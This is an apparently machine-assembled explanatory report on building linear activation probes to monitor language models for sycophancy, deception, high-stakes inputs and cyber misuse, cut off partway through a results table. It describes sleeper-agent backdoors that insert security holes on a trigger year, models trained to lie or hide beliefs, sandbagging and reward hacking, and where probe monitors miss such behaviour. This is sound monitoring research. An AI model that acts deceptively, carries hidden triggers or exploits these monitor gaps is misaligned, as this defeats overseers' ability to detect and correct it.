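# Linear probes for behavioural labels in language model activations: data, normalisation, PCA, logistic regression and calibrated probabilities

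## What a linear probe on a language model is

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a yes-or-no label from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. In AI safety the label usually concerns behaviour, such as whether a reply flatters the user at the expense of the truth or helps someone write malware. To build a probe, researchers run the language model on texts whose labels they already know, store the activations, and fit the classifier to them without changing the language model. The finished probe gives each new text a score, and an operator can treat scores above some level as an alarm.

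### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces from a fixed vocabulary, such as a common word, a fragment of a rare one or a punctuation mark. A program called the tokeniser cuts the text into these tokens. The model stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the vocabulary, called the token's embedding, and starts its computation from the embeddings of the tokens in the text.

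The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this stack in a way that makes probes easy to understand. Every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. A layer takes its input from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in; researchers say that it "reads from" and "writes to" the stream. After layer ℓ the stream at one position is therefore a plain sum:

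x(ℓ) = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer ℓ

In each layer, attention carries information between positions, and the other part works on each position separately. In the usual design, information flows only forwards, so the vector at the last token of a reply can depend on the whole conversation up to that point, while the vector at the reply's first token can depend only on that token and the ones before it.

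The vector x(ℓ) for one token at one layer is called an activation. Its length ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, a 300-token reply produces 300 × 32 = 9,600 activations, or about 39 million numbers. A normal chat service discards nearly all of them once the reply is complete.

Any one of those numbers may not mean anything by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with the matrices that act on it, would not change the model's behaviour. Anyone looking for a behaviour in an activation therefore has to consider combinations of dimensions, and the simplest combination is a weighted sum. The model's own layers also use weighted sums, since each layer takes its input from the stream by linear projection, apart from a rescaling step.

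### Score and probability

A linear probe computes such a weighted sum. For an activation x, its score is

s = w·x + b

where w is a vector with one weight per dimension and b is a single number, the bias. The dot product w·x multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function then squeezes the score into the range between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

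For a three-dimensional activation x = (2, −1, 0.5) and a probe with w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5, the weighted sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1. Adding b gives a score of 0.6, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.65. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and each additional point of score multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. The probe is calibrated at this score if about 65% of the replies that receive it show the behaviour, which the formula alone does not guarantee.

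The activations with a score of exactly 0 form a flat surface that divides the space in two. The vector w is perpendicular to this surface. People call w the probe's direction because the score measures how far an activation lies along it.

Training the probe adjusts only w and b, which total 4,097 numbers when activations have 4,096 dimensions, compared with billions in the language model. The activations can be saved first and the probe fitted later. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, saved activations from a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and then fitted their probes with the logistic regression routine in scikit-learn, a standard Python library. A reply has an activation for each token, but the formula takes only one, so a pooling rule has to combine the activations into one vector or the per-token scores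 into one score.

### A running example, and how to measure a probe

This report uses an invented example throughout. A company wants to know when its model gives sycophantic replies, which agree with or praise the user where an honest reply would not. The model's activations have 4,096 dimensions. In real use only 2% of replies are sycophantic, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 20 sycophantic replies. The company therefore trains a probe on 1,000 labelled replies chosen so that 500 are sycophantic and 500 are not.

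With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 replies, the probe has more weights than examples, so some flat surface will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, whatever the labels are. If the company had labelled its 1,000 replies by tossing a coin, a probe could still reach 100% accuracy on those replies, but it would get about 50% on new ones.

For this reason, developers split their data into three sets. They fit w and b on the training set and use the validation set to choose between versions of the probe, such as probes on different layers. They leave the test set untouched until the end, then report the probe's performance on it. In the example, the validation and test sets each contain 200 further replies, half of them sycophantic.

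The split between training and test data has to keep related examples together. One of Tillman and Mossing's tasks was to tell the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. They drew five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times, so all the answers to a question had the same label. They made sure that no question appeared in both the training and the test set, because a probe could otherwise have scored well just by matching questions.

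Accuracy mixes up two kinds of error, so most work on monitoring reports two rates. The true positive rate is the share of positive cases that the probe flags, and the false positive rate is the share of negative cases that it flags. Say the sycophancy probe flags every test reply with a score above 0:

- It flags 80 of the 100 sycophantic replies, a true positive rate of 80%.
- It flags 5 of the 100 others, a false positive rate of 5%.

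Both rates depend on the threshold. Raising it lowers both or leaves them where they are. To compare probes without settling on a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other. It equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. For a tiny test set:

- Two sycophantic replies score 2.0 and 0.5; two others score 1.0 and −1.0.
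- The sycophantic reply has the higher score in 3 of the 4 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC covers every threshold, so a high value can hide weak performance at the thresholds an operator would choose. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. Their best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development datasets, but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases.

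### From image networks to deployed monitors

The method comes from research on images. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of image-classification networks. They compared these probes to thermometers placed throughout a machine, and kept them from influencing the network. In ResNet-50, an image network, the probes' error fell almost without interruption from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers.

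Alain and Bengio explained the fall in probe error by arguing that the layers make existing information easier to use. A layer cannot add information about the picture, because it computes its output entirely from the layer before. Similarly, a photograph of a lion and a printout of the same file as raw code contain the same information, but a person can recognise the lion much more easily in the photograph. A probe therefore measures whether a linear classifier can recover the label from a given layer. It does not show that the network learned the concept or uses it. In Alain and Bengio's own experiments, for example, random weights alone reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2% in an untrained network for handwritten digits.

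Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, applied the idea to language models and the truth of statements. They wrote 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained a classifier on the activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it was not a linear probe. On Meta's OPT-6.7b it reached 71% accuracy at the best of the five layers they tried. The same kind of classifier on top of BERT, an older and smaller language model, reached 54%, hardly better than guessing.

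A 2024 post by Anthropic came closer to today's use. Its researchers had trained "sleeper agents", which are models with planted bad behaviour. One of them wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. To find a direction, the researchers took two short texts in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful. It answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other, and they subtracted one text's activation from the other's. They then projected the activation at the last token of each new prompt onto this direction, before the model had started its reply. This projection predicted the bad behaviour with an AUROC of 99.3%.

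Anthropic's researchers explained why that figure is less impressive than it sounds. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The difference between prompts that did and did not trigger the behaviour was among the largest in the activations, so almost any sensible method would have found it. Planting the behaviour may have made the difference so large, so the result does not show that a bad tendency that arose by itself would stand out in the same way.

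Since then, probes have moved from research into products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind uses them against misuse in the public versions of Gemini. OpenAI uses them in its internal monitoring, and its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0", below a reviewer that is itself a language model. The range of labels has also grown. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating on the task. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in such results.

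### Why read activations when the text is there

A company can monitor its language model with a probe, which works on activations that the model has computed anyway. It could instead give the text to a second language model and ask for a verdict, but the main objection to this is the price. Kramár and colleagues note that it can double the cost of the service if the second model is about as capable as the first.

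*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, gives figures for the difference in computation. A probe that uses all layers of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 dimensions needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, about 377,000. A small text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The sycophancy probe of the running example uses one layer, so it needs 8,192 operations per token, roughly a millionth of what the classifier needs.

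A dot product takes so little time that the probe can score every token as the model produces it, which lets the operator stop a reply partway through. Cunningham and colleagues used this speed to build a system in which a probe scores every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more compute. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5% of conversations.

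By Alain and Bengio's argument, activations cannot contain more information about the text than the text itself, because the model computes them from it. But they contain the results of a large model's processing, which a small classifier reading the text would have to reproduce with less capacity. When the label concerns what this particular model will do next, as with the sleeper agents, the text alone may not be enough to predict the label without knowing how the model reacts to it.

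The measurements fit this modest reading. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two text classifiers agreed with each other more than a probe's scores agreed with those of a small text classifier, and that combining the probe with the small classifier worked better than using either alone. McKenzie and colleagues also got better results by combining a probe with a text monitor, even one that was worse than the probe. But the best well-prompted large language model in their comparison outperformed the probe, catching 55% of the high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 1%, while the probe caught 43%.

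The operation counts leave out the work of building a probe. As Tillman and Mossing stress, a probe needs labelled examples, whereas prompting a language model does not. Each new model also needs its own probe, because a direction fitted to one model does not work on another.

Other methods also reuse computation the model has already done. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) appends a short instruction after each of Claude's replies and has Claude judge the safety of the conversation. The intermediate results for the conversation are still in memory, so the only extra computation is processing the instruction and generating a few tokens. At a false positive rate of 1%, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful. It still takes far more computation than a probe's dot product, and the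 verdict is available only once the reply is finished.

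## Defining the behaviour and labelling the examples

A developer has to decide whether a behavioural label describes the user's message, the model's reply, or what the model does next. This choice determines when in the conversation the label becomes true or false, and therefore which activations a probe may read. It also determines how the developer can find the correct label for each example.

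### What the label refers to

Some labels describe the input. A message asking for help because a dam may fail is high-stakes whatever the model answers, so a probe can run on the user's message and flag it before the reply begins. In a longer conversation, any speaker may say something that makes it high-stakes, so the probe runs on every turn.

Sycophancy is a property of the finished reply. If a user writes that Bishkek is in Germany, the model is sycophantic only if it agrees. The probe therefore uses activations from the tokens of the reply, which also reflect the user's claim.

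A probe meant to predict a refusal before it happens must read only tokens that come before the refusal. If its training activations include the words "I'm sorry, but", it will learn to recognise a refusal that is already under way. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes on the activation of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the prompt. They labelled each prompt by letting the model finish and checking whether it had answered or refused. Their probe made a prediction only when its confidence passed a threshold, set on validation data so that at least 90% of its predictions were right. It made a prediction for 83% of the prompts in a set of malicious and harmless requests, but for only about 15% in one set of answerable and unanswerable questions. The probes did worse when the model's output was longer. They also failed to predict whether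 the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong, which depends on knowledge the model lacks.

When a model reasons at length before it answers, the outcome may still be open at the end of the prompt. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) sampled ten replies to each prompt from four reasoning models. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23% and 88% of the prompts led to mixed outcomes, so a single yes-or-no label per prompt would have been too coarse. They cut each reply into sentences, restarted the model after every sentence and let it finish at least ten times. If seven of ten completions comply with a harmful request, that sentence gets the label 0.7. Small differences in wording had large effects. For one prompt, the model complied 70% of the time when the reply opened with "Okay, so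 I need to" and 40% of the time when it opened with "Alright, so I need to". A reply of 50 sentences needs at least 500 completions, which is practical for labelling training data but not for live monitoring.

Linear probes trained on these labels predicted the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy, and did best on refusals. Kortukov and colleagues then trained the same kind of probe only on activations from final answers. It was much worse at predicting the outcome from early reasoning, and matched the first probes only once the answer had begun. A developer who wants advance warning therefore cannot apply a probe trained on final answers to earlier reasoning.

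*Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) illustrates another limit of probes that read only the prompt. It samples four answers per prompt, and such a probe gives all four the same score, even if only one shows the behaviour.

### Contrast pairs

If the company in the running example collects sycophantic and honest replies from wherever it finds them, the two groups will also differ in topic, length and tone. A contrast pair avoids much of this. It consists of two texts that are alike except for the behaviour, so that subtracting one activation from the other removes what they share:

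x⁺ − x⁻ = (shared part + behaviour) − shared part = behaviour

Real pairs never match this ideal, and any other difference between the two texts also affects the result. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses three pair designs from earlier work. The system prompt in the table is the instructions that an operator places before the conversation.

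| Behaviour | The same in both texts | Different | Tokens the probe reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | A request for a fact, and a true statement about Pluto without its last five words | The system prompt describes the assistant as honest or as deceptive | The unfinished statement (7 of 56 tokens) |
| Sycophancy | A professor's claim that Bishkek is in Germany | The reply names Germany or Kyrgyzstan | The reply (12 of 84 tokens, or 14 of 86) |
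| High stakes | The general subject area | A dam that may fail, or the design of a park | The user's message (24 of 55 tokens, or 19 of 50) |

The two texts in each deception pair contain the same statement and differ only in the instruction, so the probe cannot use the statement's wording to tell them apart. But the model never states anything false in these examples. The probe learns what the activations look like after an instruction to deceive, and its developer has to assume that they look similar when the model actually deceives someone.

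The sycophancy pairs differ in the reply. One of the two texts contains the behaviour itself, but it also agrees with the user and is false. To stop a probe from scoring well by detecting agreement alone, the dataset includes replies that agree with a user who is right, which make up 29% of the honest examples. Anthropic's pair for the sleeper agents also differs in the reply, which is a single word, "yes" in one text and "no" in the other.

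Test sets also differ in whether the system prompt or the answer changes between honest and deceptive examples. In Bajwa and Poesio's AI Liar set, each of 27 scenarios has one answer that is honest under one system prompt and deceptive under another, so nobody could label the answers without the system prompt. Their Roleplaying set keeps the system prompt fixed and has an honest and a deceptive answer for each of 371 scenarios.

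### Masking the tokens that state the label

In the deception pairs, the system prompt contains the word "honest" or "deceptive". A probe that read those tokens could separate the classes perfectly by detecting that one word, but it would be useless on conversations without it. Developers therefore define a token mask, a list of the positions the probe may read, and leave out any text that states the label. If the company produces its sycophantic examples with the instruction "flatter the user", it has to keep that instruction out of the mask.

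Even with the instruction masked, attention can carry its influence into the activations of the reply, so a probe that reads only the reply may still learn to detect that someone has asked for flattery. The company can test for this by adding replies in which the model ignored the instruction and answered honestly.

Ordinary content can also reveal the label. In the sycophancy data, every sycophantic reply follows a false claim, while some of the honest replies follow a true one. A probe with access to the claim could improve its accuracy by detecting falsehood, so Bajwa and Poesio mask the claim. They also mask the fixed markers that separate the turns of a chat. These markers are the same in both classes and made up 53% of the tokens in a high-stakes training example, so they diluted any average over all tokens.

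### Labels from a language model judge

A few labels need no judgement. To measure sycophancy, Kortukov and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and chose posts where most readers had blamed the poster. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it contained the forum's abbreviation for "not at fault". Labelling most other behaviours requires reading the text, and for thousands of examples developers usually give this work to a language model, called a judge.

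McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each text from 1 to 10, along with its confidence in the rating. They labelled texts rated 1 to 3 as low-stakes and those rated 8 to 10 as high-stakes, and dropped texts with ratings in between or with low confidence. To check the labels, the researchers rated 20 texts from each of their six test sets by hand. They agreed with GPT-4o on whether a text was high-stakes in 87% of cases, and with each other in only 78%. The figures were lowest, at 75% and 58%, for a set of provocative prompts that often require cultural background knowledge. A better judge model would not remove this disagreement among people about what counts as high-stakes.

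Removing ambiguous texts gives cleaner labels but an easier test. The hand-rated texts came from sets whose ambiguous cases had already been removed, and a probe in use will encounter such cases every day. McKenzie and colleagues also point out that GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data. Their probe may have learned to predict which texts GPT-4o labels as high-stakes rather than which texts are high-stakes, and a test that uses GPT-4o's labels could not detect this.

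Label noise does the most damage when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the company uses a judge that labels 95% of each class correctly to search 25,000 real replies, 500 of which are sycophantic. The judge correctly labels 475 of the sycophantic replies, but it also labels 1,225 (5%) of the 24,500 honest replies as sycophantic. Only 28% of the 1,700 replies labelled sycophantic are correctly labelled. The company would have to check these replies by hand, run a second judge over them, or produce its positive examples another way.

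### Checking what the model knew

If a model names the wrong country for a city, it may be lying or it may not know. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) use a common definition of a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. Researchers can't observe this belief directly, so they check whether the model answers correctly when the prompt gives it no reason to lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) gives such a rule for instructed lies in Liars' Bench, a dataset of honest and lying replies. Under this rule, a wrong answer counts as a lie if the model had orders to deceive and gets the same statement right without them.

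Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, filtered two datasets in this way. The first was MASK, a benchmark that asks a question neutrally and then again under pressure, for instance from a boss who insists on the wrong date. They kept only the questions the model answered correctly without pressure. For a spam-detection task, they asked the model whether each email was spam and compared the raw scores it gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next token. They kept a spam email if "Yes" scored higher than "No", for example 3.1 against 1.4. They note that this rule also keeps emails on which the model is almost undecided, and suggest requiring a larger gap.

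The check is less convincing when the model plays a role, since it may then treat the false statement as true within the role. It is weaker still for models trained to deceive. A model trained to call the sky green may now treat this as true, or it may have learned a fixed response without believing it. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One model from earlier work, trained to act on a secret belief that the user is female, still assumed the user was male 23% of the time. If these models are not lying, a probe that fails to flag their false statements is not wrong, and the published scores of lie detectors are hard to interpret.

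### The model's own text and borrowed text

Data is on-policy if the monitored model wrote the replies, and off-policy if they come from a script, a dataset or another model. Researchers can collect activations from both. Off-policy data is convenient for rare behaviour because the company could have another model write 500 sycophantic replies instead of searching for them. But the resulting activations come from the monitored model processing sycophantic text, and they may differ from its activations when it produces such text.

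Using text from another model can also make the labels ambiguous. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that underperform on purpose, notes that a weaker model's honest attempts can look like underperformance when compared with a stronger model's.

Cooney and colleagues compared two probes that differ in this respect. The Apollo probe, named after Apollo Research, learns from scripted statements like the one about Pluto. For the Did-You-Lie probe, the model itself answered questions about cities, honestly or dishonestly as instructed, and then said whether it had lied. This probe reads the activation at the model's "yes" or "no". The researchers tested both probes on lies requested by a prompt and on lies by 13 models they had trained to hide something. The table shows median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest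 replies not flagged. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Probe | Measure | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo (scripted text) | Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Apollo (scripted text) | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie (model's own text) | Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Did-You-Lie (model's own text) | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The on-policy probe kept more of its balanced accuracy, but both probes ended with the same AUROC. They ranked the trained lies about equally well, so the gap in balanced accuracy probably comes from where the thresholds fell. The probes also used activations from different tokens, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of on-policy data.

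A further experiment helps to explain the drop. In two of the trained lies, the model secretly assumed the user's gender but denied knowing it. When Cooney and colleagues produced the same behaviour with a system prompt instead of training, the Apollo probe still scored close to chance, which means it had not learned to recognise this sort of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, so its lower score on the trained models seems to result from the training.

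### From synthetic pairs to real conversations

McKenzie and colleagues measured how much performance a probe for high-stakes inputs loses when it moves from synthetic text to other sources. To make the synthetic text, GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same subject area and the same kinds of people. In one pair, a class discovers that a chemical plant is poisoning the local sea, and another class is losing interest in its compost heap. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, with instructions to keep the two messages as similar as the situations allowed. This gave about 8,000 messages in four languages and a range of lengths and tones.

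In an earlier attempt, the researchers had simply asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, but particular words made the two kinds too easy to tell apart. They therefore trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in a text and how often each occurs, and removed the messages that contained the most telling words, such as "crisis" and "emergency" for high-stakes messages and "minor" and "whiskers" for low-stakes ones. Some of the problem remained, since the finished probe rated a harmless message about a food delivery as high-stakes because it mentioned emergency exit doors, and changed its prediction when the researchers deleted "emergency".

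The six test sets came from elsewhere:

- conversations between people and an AI assistant, many with harmful requests
- synthetic dialogues in which a model uses software tools
- medical reports
- conversations between doctors and patients
- social media posts, many about mental health
- prompts written to provoke harmful output

The researchers used samples from the first four external sets during development and kept the last two entirely for the final test. The probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages and averaged 0.916 across the six external sets, still far better than a classifier based on word counts. Some errors came from missing context. Very short posts such as "What's the schedule?" caused false positives, and looking up a share price counts as high-stakes only if one knows that a financial company will trade on it.

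McKenzie and colleagues compared the probe with language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, some only prompted and others fine-tuned on the same synthetic data. The probe scored a higher average AUROC than every 1-billion-parameter model and the prompted versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. It scored lower than a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the two largest prompted models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B.

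A small amount of data from the intended use narrowed this gap. After training the probe on synthetic messages, the researchers continued training it on examples from the development sets, half of them high-stakes. As few as 32 examples clearly improved the probe, and with more it overtook the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Even with 256 real examples, a probe trained on both synthetic and real data did better than one trained on the real examples alone. The researchers did not give the fine-tuned language models the same extra examples, which might have improved those models as well.

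### Labelling parts of a conversation

A single label is crude for a long conversation. An AI agent may work through dozens of harmless steps, receive one harmful request, refuse it and carry on. If the developer labels the whole conversation "harmful", the refusal becomes a training example of harm.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI (2026) labelled smaller pieces of text. Their monitor reads the activations of the company's model Beam. A judge divided each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, then took every chunk through a fixed series of questions about the company's policy on cyberattacks. When an answer was uncertain, the judge asked more specific questions or followed both branches. A chunk received a label only if all remaining branches led to the same verdict.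 Unlabelled chunks stayed in the conversation as context but did not count in training. The training set had about 1.04 million labelled chunks from 52,387 conversations, and 22% of the chunks were harmful.

To test the value of these labels, Alfano and colleagues trained pairs of monitors that differed only in whether they used chunk labels or conversation labels. They measured AUROC only over false positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. In one pair, the monitor with chunk labels scored 0.900 at finding harmful requests and 0.863 at finding harmful assistance, while the monitor with conversation labels scored 0.641 and 0.614. Conversation labels were slightly better for deciding whether a conversation contained any harm, with 0.958 against 0.947. Chunk labels are therefore worth the effort mainly for an operator who wants to intervene at the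 right point in a conversation.

The finished activation monitor detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks in the test set, while a text monitor based on Moonshot's language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. The researchers set both thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. At these thresholds, the activation monitor also flagged more of the harmless chunks (10.8% against 7.2%), but it still performed better when the researchers compared the two over the whole range of low false positive rates.

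Two features of the experiment favoured the activation monitor. It was trained using the same judge that supplied the test labels, whereas Kimi K3 was given only a prompt and one call per chunk. The monitor is also a small recurrent network, with about 350,000 weights, that carries information from one token to the next, rather than a linear probe. A simpler network that scored each token separately found 83.3% of the harmful chunks.

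The judge's labels were also sometimes wrong. In harmful conversations, the monitor flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless, compared with 0.8% in conversations without any harm. When the researchers read some of these apparent false alarms, many seemed to contain harm that the judge had missed.

Like McKenzie and colleagues' probe, the monitor did better on synthetic data than on real traffic, even though its training set included both. At the same thresholds, it caught 97.8% of the harmful conversations that an automated attacker generated and 92.5% of those from deployment. It flagged 2.5% of the harmless synthetic conversations and 6.9% of the harmless ones from deployment.

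## Choosing the layer and combining the tokens

Once the token mask is fixed, the developer still has to choose which layer the probe reads and which pooling rule combines the tokens.

### Choosing a layer by cross-validation

Developers can choose a layer by fitting a probe on each one and comparing the results. Accuracy on the training examples doesn't help them compare, because it will be close to 100% on almost every layer, so they often use five-fold cross-validation. They divide the training set into five equal parts, fit a probe on four and test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. Both texts of a contrast pair must go into the same part. The average of the five results is the layer's estimate. For the company's 1,000 replies and 32 layers, this takes 160 quick fits on saved activations, and it leaves the validation set free for other decisions.

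Bajwa and Poesio ran this search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. This was layer 12 for deception, 20 for high stakes and 19 for sycophancy. For deception, the choice was not clear-cut, since every layer from 11 to 20 had an AUROC of at least 0.996. They suggest that more complex behaviours become readable in later layers, because their deception pairs differ only in how the system prompt describes the assistant, while the stakes of a message depend on a whole situation.

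A layer position that works well in one model does not carry over to another. McKenzie and colleagues, who supplied the high-stakes training data, chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, which is 39% of the way up. Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 20, which is 62.5% of the way up, though they used a different selection criterion too. The best layer can also depend on the probe. Alfano and colleagues tried three layers for each of six probe designs. On their validation data, layer 26 did best for three designs and layer 30 for the other three.

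Choosing the layer on the test set inflates the reported result, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually high partly by luck. Suppose a probe would be right on 80% of new replies whichever of the 32 layers it used. On a test set of 200 replies, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points. If the 32 measurements were independent, the highest would average about 86%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their probes make many of the same errors and the inflation is smaller.

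Making any other choice using the test data causes the same problem. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes from 100 random starting points, called seeds, and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data. For one linear probe, the chosen seed had a weighted error of 8.6% on the test data, while the seed that did best on the test data had 4.7%. Reporting the lower figure would have nearly halved the apparent error, with no way to tell how much of the improvement was luck.

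Cross-validation only estimates performance on more data of the same kind. The layer that does best on synthetic pairs may not do best on real conversations, so a company with some labelled real replies should compare its best-scoring layers on those too.

A developer can also use several layers instead of choosing one. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) describes classifiers that combine the tokens within each layer and then combine the layers, using an average, a maximum or learned weights. The learned versions have more weights to fit.

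### The pooling rules

Let x(1), …, x(n) be the activations of the tokens in the mask at the chosen layer, and let s(t) = w·x(t) + b be the score of token t. The table gives the usual rules for turning these into one score. Its last column shows the result of each rule for a 100-token reply in which the 50th token scores +8 and the other 99 score −1.

| Rule | Score of the whole reply | In the example |
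|---|---|---|
| Last token | s(n) | −1 |
| Mean | (s(1) + … + s(n)) / n | −0.91 |
| Maximum | the largest s(t) | 8 |
| Softmax-weighted | Σ a(t)·s(t), with a(t) = exp(s(t)/φ) / Σ exp(s(j)/φ) | −0.48 for φ = 5 |
| Learned attention | Σ a(t)·(v·x(t)) + b, with a(t) = exp(q·x(t)) / Σ exp(q·x(j)) | 9a − 1, where a is the weight on the 50th token |
| Exponential moving average | the largest e(t), with e(t) = α·s(t) + (1 − α)·e(t−1) and e(0) = 0 | 3.5 for α = 0.5 |
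| Maximum of rolling means | the largest mean of T consecutive scores | −0.1 for T = 10 |

The mean is (8 − 99) / 100 = −0.91, so a probe that flags scores above 0 would not flag this reply. With mean pooling, at least 12 of the 100 tokens would have to score +8 to outweigh the ordinary tokens. The maximum depends only on the highest-scoring token, so it is +8 here and the probe would flag the reply.

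The other rules lie between these two. Softmax weighting gives higher-scoring tokens more weight, and the temperature φ sets how much more. A very large φ gives the mean, and a φ close to 0 gives the maximum. In the example, lowering φ from 5 to 1 raises the score from −0.48 to 7.89. Learned attention trains two vectors, q to set each token's weight and v to set its score. If v gives the same token scores as w, as assumed in the table, the reply scores above 0 when the 50th token gets more than a ninth of the weight.

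The moving average and the rolling mean both depend on token order. With α = 0.5, the moving average gives each token half the weight of the one after it, so a single high score still has a large effect. A rolling mean over 10 tokens stays low unless several tokens close together score high.

For a linear probe, the mean of the scores equals the score of the mean activation:

(1/n) Σ (w·x(t) + b) = w·((1/n) Σ x(t)) + b

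The company can therefore store one averaged vector per reply for training. In use, the probe can score each token as it appears and keep a running average, which will end up equal to the score of the averaged vector. This works only if the scores are averaged before the sigmoid is applied. Two tokens with scores of 4 and 0 have a mean score of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, but their separate probabilities average 0.74.

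The highest token score can differ from the score of a max-pooled vector, which is easy to miss because "max pooling" can refer to either method. *The Hidden States Cookbook* (2026), a study of classifiers for customer conversations, uses the term for taking the largest value in each dimension separately. The resulting vector may not match the activation of any token in the text. If w = (1, 1) and b = 0, two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score 1, so the maximum score is 1. The largest values per dimension form the vector (1, 1), which scores 2.

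### Why a maximum raises more false alarms on long texts

Taking the maximum cures dilution but creates the opposite fault, because every additional token is another chance to cross the threshold. Say that 1 in 10,000 harmless tokens scores above it. If tokens were independent, the share of harmless texts with at least one such token would be 1 − 0.9999ⁿ:

- 1% of texts with 100 tokens
- 9.5% of texts with 1,000 tokens
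- 63% of texts with 10,000 tokens

Scores of neighbouring tokens tend to rise and fall together, so the real increase is slower. With an average, by contrast, a single odd token has less effect the more harmless tokens are included.

A higher threshold reduces these false alarms but misses more of the behaviour. Rolling means also reduce them, by requiring high scores from several tokens in a row. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a softer version that replaces the maximum over windows with a softmax-weighted average.

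A probe can also be trained for use with the maximum token score. Alfano and colleagues trained a monitor for cyber misuse, giving the most weight to the highest-scoring tokens in each chunk of text. In harmless chunks, this lowers the scores most likely to cause a false alarm. They then tested the monitor on 3,217 harmless coding sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens. It flagged 0.56% of them, at thresholds set to flag no more than 5% of the harmless validation conversations. The validation conversations were deliberately difficult, so the low rate partly reflects easier material, but it shows that checking every token of a long session need not produce constant alarms.

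### Three behaviours on one model

Bajwa and Poesio compared pooling rules across three behaviours on the same 8-billion-parameter model. They computed directions either as the difference between the two classes' mean activations or by logistic regression, and combined each method with last-token and mean pooling, giving four probes. A fifth probe learned its attention weights together with the logistic regression.

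The table shows each probe's AUROC on data that differs from its training data. The deception sets are AI Liar, which varies the system prompt, and Roleplaying, which varies the answer. The high-stakes set consists of real conversations with an assistant. In the sycophancy set, a professor makes a claim about arithmetic, such as 18 − 12 = 5.

| Probe | Deception: AI Liar | Deception: Roleplaying | High stakes | Sycophancy |
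|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.959 | 0.669 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
| Difference of means, mean | 0.992 | 0.654 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
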